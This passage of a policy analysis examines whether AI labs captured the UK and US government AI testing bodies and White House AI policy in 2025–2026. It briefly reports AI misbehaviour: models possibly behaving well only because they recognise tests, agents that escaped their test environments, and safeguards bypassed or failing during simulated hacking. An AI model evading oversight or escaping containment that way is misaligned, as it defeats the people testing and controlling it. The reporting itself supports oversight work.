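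The episode reflects less well on the institute's competence. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar accidents shortly before, so people evidently don't learn how to prevent one by working at a lab. They may even pick up the labs' overconfidence about containing a model, though government hackers with no lab background might have made the same mistake with agents this capable.

UK AISI's riskiest hacking tests were still on hold when OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September and rated the model's hacking ability as "critical". *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested Astra that week. Unless the institute made an exception, it did so without those tests.

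### Access that others can withdraw

In April 2024, five months after the institute opened, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not yet let it test new models before release. Access then improved a great deal, and by October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were describing sustained cooperation. Irving also joined in April 2024, and better staff may have made the institute more useful to the labs. But governments were also pressing companies for safety promises, including at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the improvement can't be credited to hiring alone.

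Several launches in September 2026 showed how little the cooperation guaranteed.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No; Anthropic limited it to American organisations |
| Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | It tested the model in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly not |

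Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, while giving American testers access to Mythos 5.1. The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

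On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who explained the request by saying "because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

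The official also said that American policy had been to review models first "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra in early September. Either the White House applied its policy unevenly or Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI, perhaps because the administration had banned exports of earlier Mythos models that summer.

Friendly relations with people who had built the institute did not prevent any of this. If personal ties could secure access, Anthropic should have been the lab least likely to refuse it, since it had hired Matt Clifford and already had Rishi Sunak as a paid adviser. The news that it had withheld Mythos 5.1 came a week after the news of Clifford's hiring.

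A British law might not have secured access either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It also notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. A lab given contradictory orders by Britain and the United States would probably obey the United States, which can ban its exports.

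Even without pressure from Washington, UK AISI has a reason to please the labs that has nothing to do with its employees' careers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A lab that found the British testers too harsh could take its next model to one of them.

### Has a finding ever delayed a launch?

There seems to be no public case of a lab postponing a release because of something UK AISI found. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, but it announced that decision before the institute published anything. One complaint in the House of Lords was that Anthropic had released two models "regardless" of the institute's findings.

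The institute influences AI labs by prompting them to repair flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the government's annual accounts, credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A flaw may need only a quick repair, and a private warning could have caused a short delay that nobody announced. But the lab alone decides whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a release.

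The Commons committee makes the same point when it says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action if the public and company assessments of a model differ. It is right about this, though legislators may be quick to see problems that legislation could solve. None of the ten gaps it identifies concerns where the institute's staff used to work. It attributes the institute's "invaluable work" to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to strengthen both.

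Even without legal powers, a strict institute could publish a damning report just before a launch, which might shame the lab into waiting. If UK AISI has never tried this, it may be because former lab staff don't want to embarrass old colleagues. It may also be because the lab could refuse to share its next model, a risk that would deter a director from any background.

### Partnerships with the companies it tests

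The AI Security Institute has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement. The institute says its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches" and allow it to "support their safety-related decisions". But The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train and create the top models. Both accounts could be true if the labs explain their safety methods but withhold their training data and techniques.

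The missing information matters in disputes like the one over Mythos 5. Training records might help show whether a model behaves well because it is safer or because it has learned to recognise tests. Former lab staff can guess some of this from experience, but only the labs can supply the rest, voluntarily or under a legal duty.

If the institute advises a lab on a safeguard and later tests it, the testers are partly checking their own colleagues' advice. Financial auditors face the same problem when their firm sells advice to a company whose accounts it examines. Former lab staff may take on the adviser's role more easily because it resembles their old job. But any institute that relies on labs' goodwill has a reason to help them, whoever works there.

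The same reliance may explain some of the institute's language. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) set out the practices that the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and would contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. It has no authority to mandate anything, and it was carrying out a commitment that the prime minister had made in September to work towards principles and standards. If the approach is too gentle, as a critic could argue from that line, ministers are responsible.

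### What it studies and what it keeps private

Staffing could explain more about what the institute studies. The seven example research areas on its website include cyber misuse, AI systems that evade human control, and AI's influence on people's views, but not discrimination by AI systems. That omission fits the complaint that lab alumni bring the labs' priorities into government. It fits equally well with the job of a "security" institute, and ministers, not researchers, decide what kind of institute Britain has. The institute also studies dangers that don't make the labs' products sound powerful and exotic. For example, it has published research on how ordinary chatbot conversations can shift people's political opinions.

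Its decisions about publication are harder to judge. The institute often has good reason to keep its research private, because a published method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot would help people who want to misuse it. But secrecy can also protect a company. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that produced an anthrax recipe in front of its reporter, which also spared the company embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute withholds a particular report for security, to keep its access, or out of sympathy with the lab. Withholding reports is the sign of softness that staffing could most plausibly explain, but it also has the least public evidence.

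Comparing UK AISI's reports on open-weight and closed models might help show whether it has been lenient. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't punish the institute by cutting off access. UK AISI has tested such models, and found that the hacking abilities of two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If its reports on open-weight models were consistently harsher or more detailed than its reports on closed ones, that would suggest the labs with closed models were getting discretion in return for access. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

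### The change at the top

The institute's leadership changed in the second half of 2026. In August, Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont as director, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete was a start-up founder and long-standing government adviser who had helped to establish the institute. Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. UKTN also reports that the government has scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the institute began.

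Leung and Irving, the institute's two best-known lab alumni, have also given up their full-time posts, and people with government careers have taken over more of the management. If the alumni had been holding the institute back, its public statements should become harsher from late 2026. The December warning about monitoring is weak evidence of such a change, because the institute had published the prediction behind it in May, when Leung was still its chief technology officer.

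## What happened at the US testing centre?

Lab alumni have held senior posts at the US testing centre too, but politicians have had far more influence over who runs it and what it publishes. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. Some staff at NIST, the centre's parent agency, reportedly objected because of his links to effective altruism, a movement whose members often consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent risks. That objection to his priorities is closer to Deepak P.'s criticism of AI safety than to a fear that Christiano would go easy on OpenAI.

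Christiano was still in the post in the summer of 2026, after a change of president and mission. If lab alumni decided how the centre behaved, its work should have stayed much the same. Its testing apparently did, as two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it had kept testing the most advanced models as it did under President Biden. But the public now sees much less of what the centre learns about American models.

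### A new name and a new mission

The centre's early work included testing models jointly with Britain's institute before their release, and NIST lists one such evaluation from 2024. No lab is known to have delayed a launch because of the institutes' joint work, but the work did lead to fixes, including Anthropic's 2025 changes to its classifiers.

The centre lost its leadership soon after President Trump took office. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that neither the centre nor NIST had a permanent head. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, who later joined Anthropic, had just announced she was leaving the centre. In a farewell post, she wrote that no other group in the federal government could match the centre's technical skill.

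When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre had never had the power to limit anyone, and the new name didn't change its legal position. But removing "safety" from the name showed the labs and the staff what the new administration wanted from the centre.

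The second renaming, in autumn 2026, is easier to explain than the first because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and other agencies have adopted it too.

### Findings about Chinese models

Since the first renaming, the centre's published evaluations of particular models all seem to concern Chinese systems. In its AI Action Plan, Trump's White House had told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China.

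The centre reached similar conclusions in most of the reports. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released by Moonshot AI in November 2025, was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. In spring 2026 it reached the same verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the gap at about eight months, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

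American labs gain from this, because a customer who worries about a Chinese model may buy an American one. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) praised the centre for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

Any rigging of the tests to flatter American companies should show in the methods, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in enough detail to check. The testers used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the Chinese developer, for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who wanted the model to look bad could have left the prompt out, and few readers would have noticed. The testers also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to make sure they had set the model up correctly, and they reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

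The comparison of safeguards does favour the American models. CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, including any classifiers, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it would have missed any extra filters on Z.ai's online service. It acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results. Its choice is defensible, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without such filters, but the results show more about what a determined attacker could do than about what an ordinary Z.ai customer would encounter.

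The American testers judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That fits UK AISI's estimate of a gap of four to seven months. The two bodies share research, so their findings aren't fully independent, but Britain has less reason than the United States to advertise an American lead.

Khanna says the centre now publishes too little about Chinese models. He complained that its latest evaluations left out findings on propaganda and censorship, although the White House's plan had asked for them. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship. It is hard to see why an American lab would have wanted that section removed, so this omission at least doesn't look like a favour to industry.

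### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run the centre. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection beforehand.

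The Commerce Department gave a blander account. One of its officials thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to her report, the department picked someone else before Burns had finished the formalities of joining. That makes it sound as though he had never really taken up the job and the White House had nothing to do with it. Both accounts could be partly true, since the White House may have objected and left the department to act. Nobody questions his ability in either account.

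Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had also just announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. The centre's director would have had to evaluate Mythos, and a director who had just left Anthropic might have had to step aside from the most important evaluation of the year. That would have been a respectable reason to choose somebody else, though a more persuasive one before Burns was hired, and it isn't the reason the department gave.

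Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Giving up the stock had already dealt with the most obvious financial conflict. Such a step reassures people who fear that an official will profit from leniency, but not a White House that dislikes the company itself.

The White House doesn't seem to have objected to lab experience in general. No one is reported to have complained about Burns's time at OpenAI, and Christiano, another OpenAI alumnus, kept his post. If later appointments followed the same pattern, the centre would hire only from labs on good terms with the president. That would be worse for impartial testing than hiring from all the labs or from none, because the staff's old loyalties would all be to the same few companies.

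Burns's removal may also put off other recruits. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told Congress in July that the government struggles to hire expert testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", as Britain does. An Anthropic researcher considering such a tour must now take into account the risk of being out of work within a week, as well as the lost pay and shares.

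### A director from outside the labs

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a scientist with a long career in the federal government and universities. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The centre became less open and less influential while he was in charge, even though critics of the revolving door might have preferred a director with his background.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials feared that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The executive order, signed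 a week earlier, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

Security is a reasonable reason to withhold some results, such as a method that defeats a model's safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold everything. UK AISI published an evaluation of Mythos within a week of the model's announcement, apparently without giving attackers anything useful.

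The halt was also less complete than it sounded. In July the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's UK AISI, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the joint assessment, Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. NIST's list also includes a later item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. In October the centre and the NSA issued guidance on handling AI incidents, and in November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that an AI system gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon.

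The centre has yet to publish a report on an American model, though it has published some American results as a comparison for Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The assessment also found that the American models tested refused sensitive biology questions more often. It shows that American models are more capable and better guarded than a Chinese one, but not whether their safeguards are good enough.

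This is roughly what one would expect if American labs had captured the centre, but there are two other explanations. Open-weight models are easier to report on because their developers can't cut off access. And the order to stop publishing came from the White House. If industry influenced that order, it did so through the president's officials, and keeping lab alumni out of the centre would not have prevented it.

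### When the company reports the result

The centre's silence leaves the labs free to describe the government's findings themselves. That summer the Commerce Department briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic then said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", quoted in Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The centre may well have said so, but it has published no report showing how long the testers tried, what they attacked or which weaknesses they found.

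Anthropic's own document on the models' safety, however, lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre, according to Transformer. OpenAI's equivalent document for GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern. It is hard to attribute this difference to testers from industry going easy on the labs, because lab alumni also held senior posts at UK AISI. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, and the American testers may also have reported flaws that the labs left out or that the government wanted to keep secret.

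Fall took part in technical meetings about Mythos, and his office seems to have tested one of the restricted models days before it went offline. But Transformer found that these tests had little influence on the outcome, which senior officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over among themselves.

He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had ousted both him and Burns. Arvind Raman, NIST's new director and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

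Fall's brief term as director can't prove that lab ties make no difference. In Fall's place, Burns might have resisted the order to stop publishing, or he might have given in sooner to show that he wasn't loyal to Anthropic. But Fall's lack of such ties didn't protect the centre's independence.

### Reporting to the White House

Politicians of both parties have objected to the secrecy. In June, Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers and AI companies build on its findings. In his August letter, Khanna asked for the specific reasons for the change of directors, the blocked reports and the removal of web pages about the centre's testing agreements with companies. Transformer reports that the pages covered agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that the department took them down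 in May without explanation.

By then the centre's line of command had become unclear. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in April, the month Burns was removed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats that account and adds that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. In November, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

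Critics quoted in that story fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could get more attention and money by being closer to the president. Elected leaders are entitled to direct a government agency, and it would also be a problem if nobody could overrule the testers. But an informal arrangement leaves no record, so if a worrying finding disappears, outsiders can't tell whether a tester softened it, a Commerce official withheld it or a presidential adviser asked for its removal.

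Political control is a separate threat from capture, though the two can combine. A president who is friendly to the labs can shield them from a strict centre, and one who dislikes a particular lab can turn the centre against it. In both cases, the testers' past jobs matter less than whether they can publish without permission. The centre has no right to do so, and no law sets out its duties. In June, the House science committee unanimously passed a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis.

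### Who benefits from a weak centre?

Congress gave the centre $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raises the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The committee's bill would provide $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost.

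In early June, OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the centre. A lab that wants little scrutiny would benefit from the centre having a small budget, because it can then test fewer models and spend less time on each. The simplest explanation for the request is that OpenAI thinks competent testing is good for safety. But a lab that had captured the centre would also want it to have a bigger budget, so the request doesn't show that OpenAI fears or expects strict treatment.

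A weak centre can hurt the labs too. When its advice has no influence, people with less technical knowledge and more political concerns make the decisions about the labs' products. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and the centre was only marginally involved. A company that believes its model is safe has a better chance of proving it to Christiano's team than to a president's staff, and it can plan a launch around a test whose rules it knows.

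The terms attached to any extra money may be better evidence of the labs' motives. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for the centre and let it license the private auditors of AI companies. The companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft also contained a clause overriding state AI laws, which most Democrats found too broad. A lab could support a better-funded centre on these terms out of self-interest, because it would be exchanging binding state rules for advice it could reject. Support for a centre that could demand access to models and publish its findings would be much harder to explain as self-interest.

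## Did investors and executives in the White House favour the industry?

The president's advisers had more power over American AI policy than any tester, and some had far more money at stake. President Trump chose several of them from venture capital and the management of technology companies, including David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan, Michael Kratsios and Scott Kupor. None of these four had built advanced models at a lab, so a rule against hiring lab alumni would probably not have excluded them.

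While investors and executives held office in the White House, policy moved towards what much of the industry wanted. But in June 2026 the same administration forced a leading lab to take its best models offline.

| Official | Industry background | Government post | Ethics terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures | AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, then co-chair of the president's science council | Part-time; waivers let him make AI and crypto policy while keeping investments in both |
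| Sriram Krishnan | Executive at technology companies; partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 | Senior AI policy adviser, appointed December 2024; announced he would leave at the end of June 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Thiel Capital; managing director of Scale AI, 2021–2025 | Director of the White House science office since March 2025 | Gave up unvested Scale AI options but kept vested ones |
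| Scott Kupor | At Andreessen Horowitz from 2009, latterly as managing partner | Director of the federal personnel office since July 2025 | Resigned from the firm and agreed to sell some shares, but kept a passive stake in 38 of its funds |

### What they kept

Sacks's terms of employment drew the most criticism. As a special government employee, he could serve up to 130 days a year and remain a partner at Craft Ventures. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and the firm sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

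Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The White House waived that rule for Sacks in March 2025, saying his remaining interests weren't substantial enough to affect his work. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) points out that outsiders can't check this, because his public filings don't give the value of those stakes. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that selling his other investments had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

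Kratsios's known financial interest was smaller. ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* shows that he held options worth between $1 million and $5 million in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, when he filed his disclosure.

In December 2025 Kupor launched the US Tech Force, which recruits about 1,000 technologists for two-year government jobs, and named the share-trading company Robinhood among its partners. He owned Robinhood shares at the time. Nobody had told him to sell them, but he sold at least $1.7 million worth in June 2026. That August, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked for an inquiry in its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026). Kupor's office said he had not needed to sell because the office had no financial relationship with Robinhood.

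The Tech Force matters more to this dispute than the Robinhood shares, because it is a revolving door by design. Its partner companies, which include OpenAI and xAI, can nominate employees, who may return to them afterwards. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that he wanted people who had spent their whole careers in the private sector to do a couple of years in government "and learn something". The recruits mostly help agencies use AI, not test it.

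### An industry or a firm?

A lab employee's shares and an investor's portfolio create different temptations. Suppose one official, an investor, owns $1 million of stock in each of ten AI companies, and another, from a lab, owns $10 million in just one of them. If scrapping a safety rule raises every company's value by 2%, each official gains $200,000. If another decision raises one company's value by 20% and lowers the other nine by about 2.2% each, the investor gains nothing, while the official from the lab gains $2 million if the favoured company is the one they own.

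Officials captured by an industry oversee all its companies less strictly, while officials captured by one firm favour it over its rivals and may treat those rivals more strictly. Sacks, with hundreds of investments, had more to gain from softer oversight of the whole industry than from favours to one firm. A lab alumnus who still held shares in one lab would gain more if officials favoured that lab.

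### What companies wanted and what they got

President Biden had ordered AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and three days later issued another that in effect ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted lighter regulation, had donated to Trump's campaign. But the change came before Kratsios or Kupor took office, and the labs kept sharing models with the US testing centre voluntarily, so the change is weak evidence that either their appointments or pressure from the labs drove policy.

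The link to lobbying is clearer with state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for federal action against them, and Sacks argued for it inside the White House. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and Sacks and Kratsios to draft a national law. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic had opposed an earlier attempt to block such laws.

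The most direct evidence of influence is a change to Trump's order on reviewing new models. In May 2026 he was about to sign a version inviting labs to let the government examine advanced models for up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks called him to argue that the delay would help China, according to R&D World. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their models (MLex, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026).

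The phone calls evidently changed the policy, but whether this was capture depends on what the public lost. Thirty days would cover a routine evaluation on UK AISI's 2024 timetable, but might be too short for a model with a large jump in ability. The review was voluntary in both versions, and the final order also ruled out requiring a licence to release a model.

Sacks had already given up his post as AI adviser by then and was co-chair of the president's science council. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or investors with significant AI interests. Zuckerberg is also a member, and Musk could reach the president without an official post. Stricter rules for full-time officials would not have stopped those calls.

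Export policy favoured one part of the industry over another. Sacks helped negotiate the sale of 500,000 advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and supported sales to China, which the Biden administration had restricted. Chipmakers such as Nvidia stood to gain, but Anthropic had urged the administration to keep the limits.

### The officials' own case

All these policies also follow from beliefs the officials stated openly. Krishnan said in September 2025 that the race with China was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025)). If that is right, selling chips abroad helps America win, and a long review before each release helps China. On state laws, Trump said that companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and that China's president faced no such obstacles. Kratsios told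 senators before his confirmation that he supported standards and testing "without imposing excessive regulatory burdens".

They also accused companies that wanted regulation of seeking capture. Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. That October, Sacks said that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic wanted state and federal rules that it could presumably follow more easily than a start-up could, so the accusation isn't absurd. But Anthropic's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad for the public.

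Someone with no investments could hold all these views. Trump probably chose the four partly because they already agreed with him, in which case their policies would have been much the same if they had sold all their investments. The waivers removed a safeguard against self-interest, but they are hard to judge by results because one would expect a sincere opponent of regulation to make the same decisions Sacks did.

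### How Anthropic's models went offline

The events of June 2026 suggest that the industry did not control the administration. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

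The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Soon after 5 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

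Amazon seems unlikely to have been trying to sabotage Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company and reported the flaw to it first. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Amazon would say only that governments often ask it about security risks.

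The National Security Agency was already pressing for controls before Jassy called, according to the Washington Post. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after discovering that it had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it cut off the telecommunications company's access when asked. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

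In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named the US testing centre as the body that makes such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part. His account is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that the centre's tests had little influence. The call probably prompted a decision that security officials had already been seeking.

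### Rivalry, politics or security?

If the whole industry had captured the White House, it would hardly have wanted this. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Kessler later said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review. That threat applies to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic.

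Capture by a competing firm would fit better, but none of the detailed accounts mentions a rival asking for the controls. OpenAI, Google and xAI all stood to win customers while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Only Anthropic received a letter, although it said that users could achieve the same results with other available models. The rivals' advantage isn't evidence that they arranged the controls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stayed publicly silent, and the administration later delayed an OpenAI model too.

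There is more evidence of political hostility. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months, and the White House had removed Collin Burns from the testing centre partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an official said that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that people who had argued for giving it a chance now doubted their judgement. Another source complained that the company had not learned to talk to this administration. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Officials probably acted because of security fears, and bad relations with Anthropic help to explain why they acted within hours and against one company.

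The people in charge had changed as well. By mid-June Sacks had stepped back from daily work, Krishnan was about to leave, and Lutnick and Bessent, who had both made their careers in finance, were leading the response (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*). The technology investors' departure is a weak explanation for the stricter policy, because Mythos had alarmed officials before Krishnan left, and Sacks still managed to weaken the review order two months after he gave up the AI post.

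Lutnick's method does give a firm an opportunity to capture government. His letter applied to one company, and Kessler confirmed that such letters, unlike export licences, don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. On 26 June Lutnick let selected trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. When officials decide privately which company to restrict and which customers to exempt, a favour is easier to grant and harder to detect than under a rule that covers every lab.

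### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump met technology executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page safety accord. They promised internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord has no deadlines or penalties.

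Trump announced the force on 4 October. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Its four leaders are Kupor; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, so at least one leader has reason to be tough on companies that signed the accord.

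The companies had begun work on their own standards body by mid-September. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let them turn it into a self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its own members. Nguyen's model, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which does this for American brokers.

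Self-regulation is attractive because the labs already employ the experts that governments struggle to hire. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, adds that independent standards and audits would be better than a regulator under White House control, and the testing centre's recent history supports this argument. But Steele (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from the experience of finance that self-regulatory bodies should have only a narrow role beside public oversight.

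A self-regulatory body could favour the whole industry by setting undemanding standards, or favour its largest members by setting standards that suit their products and burden smaller competitors. FINRA has thousands of members and an independent board with public-interest directors, which makes it harder for a few firms to dominate. An AI version would start with about six companies, so Nguyen wants it to add banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups. FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. The Commission has legal powers of its own, whereas the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority or budget.

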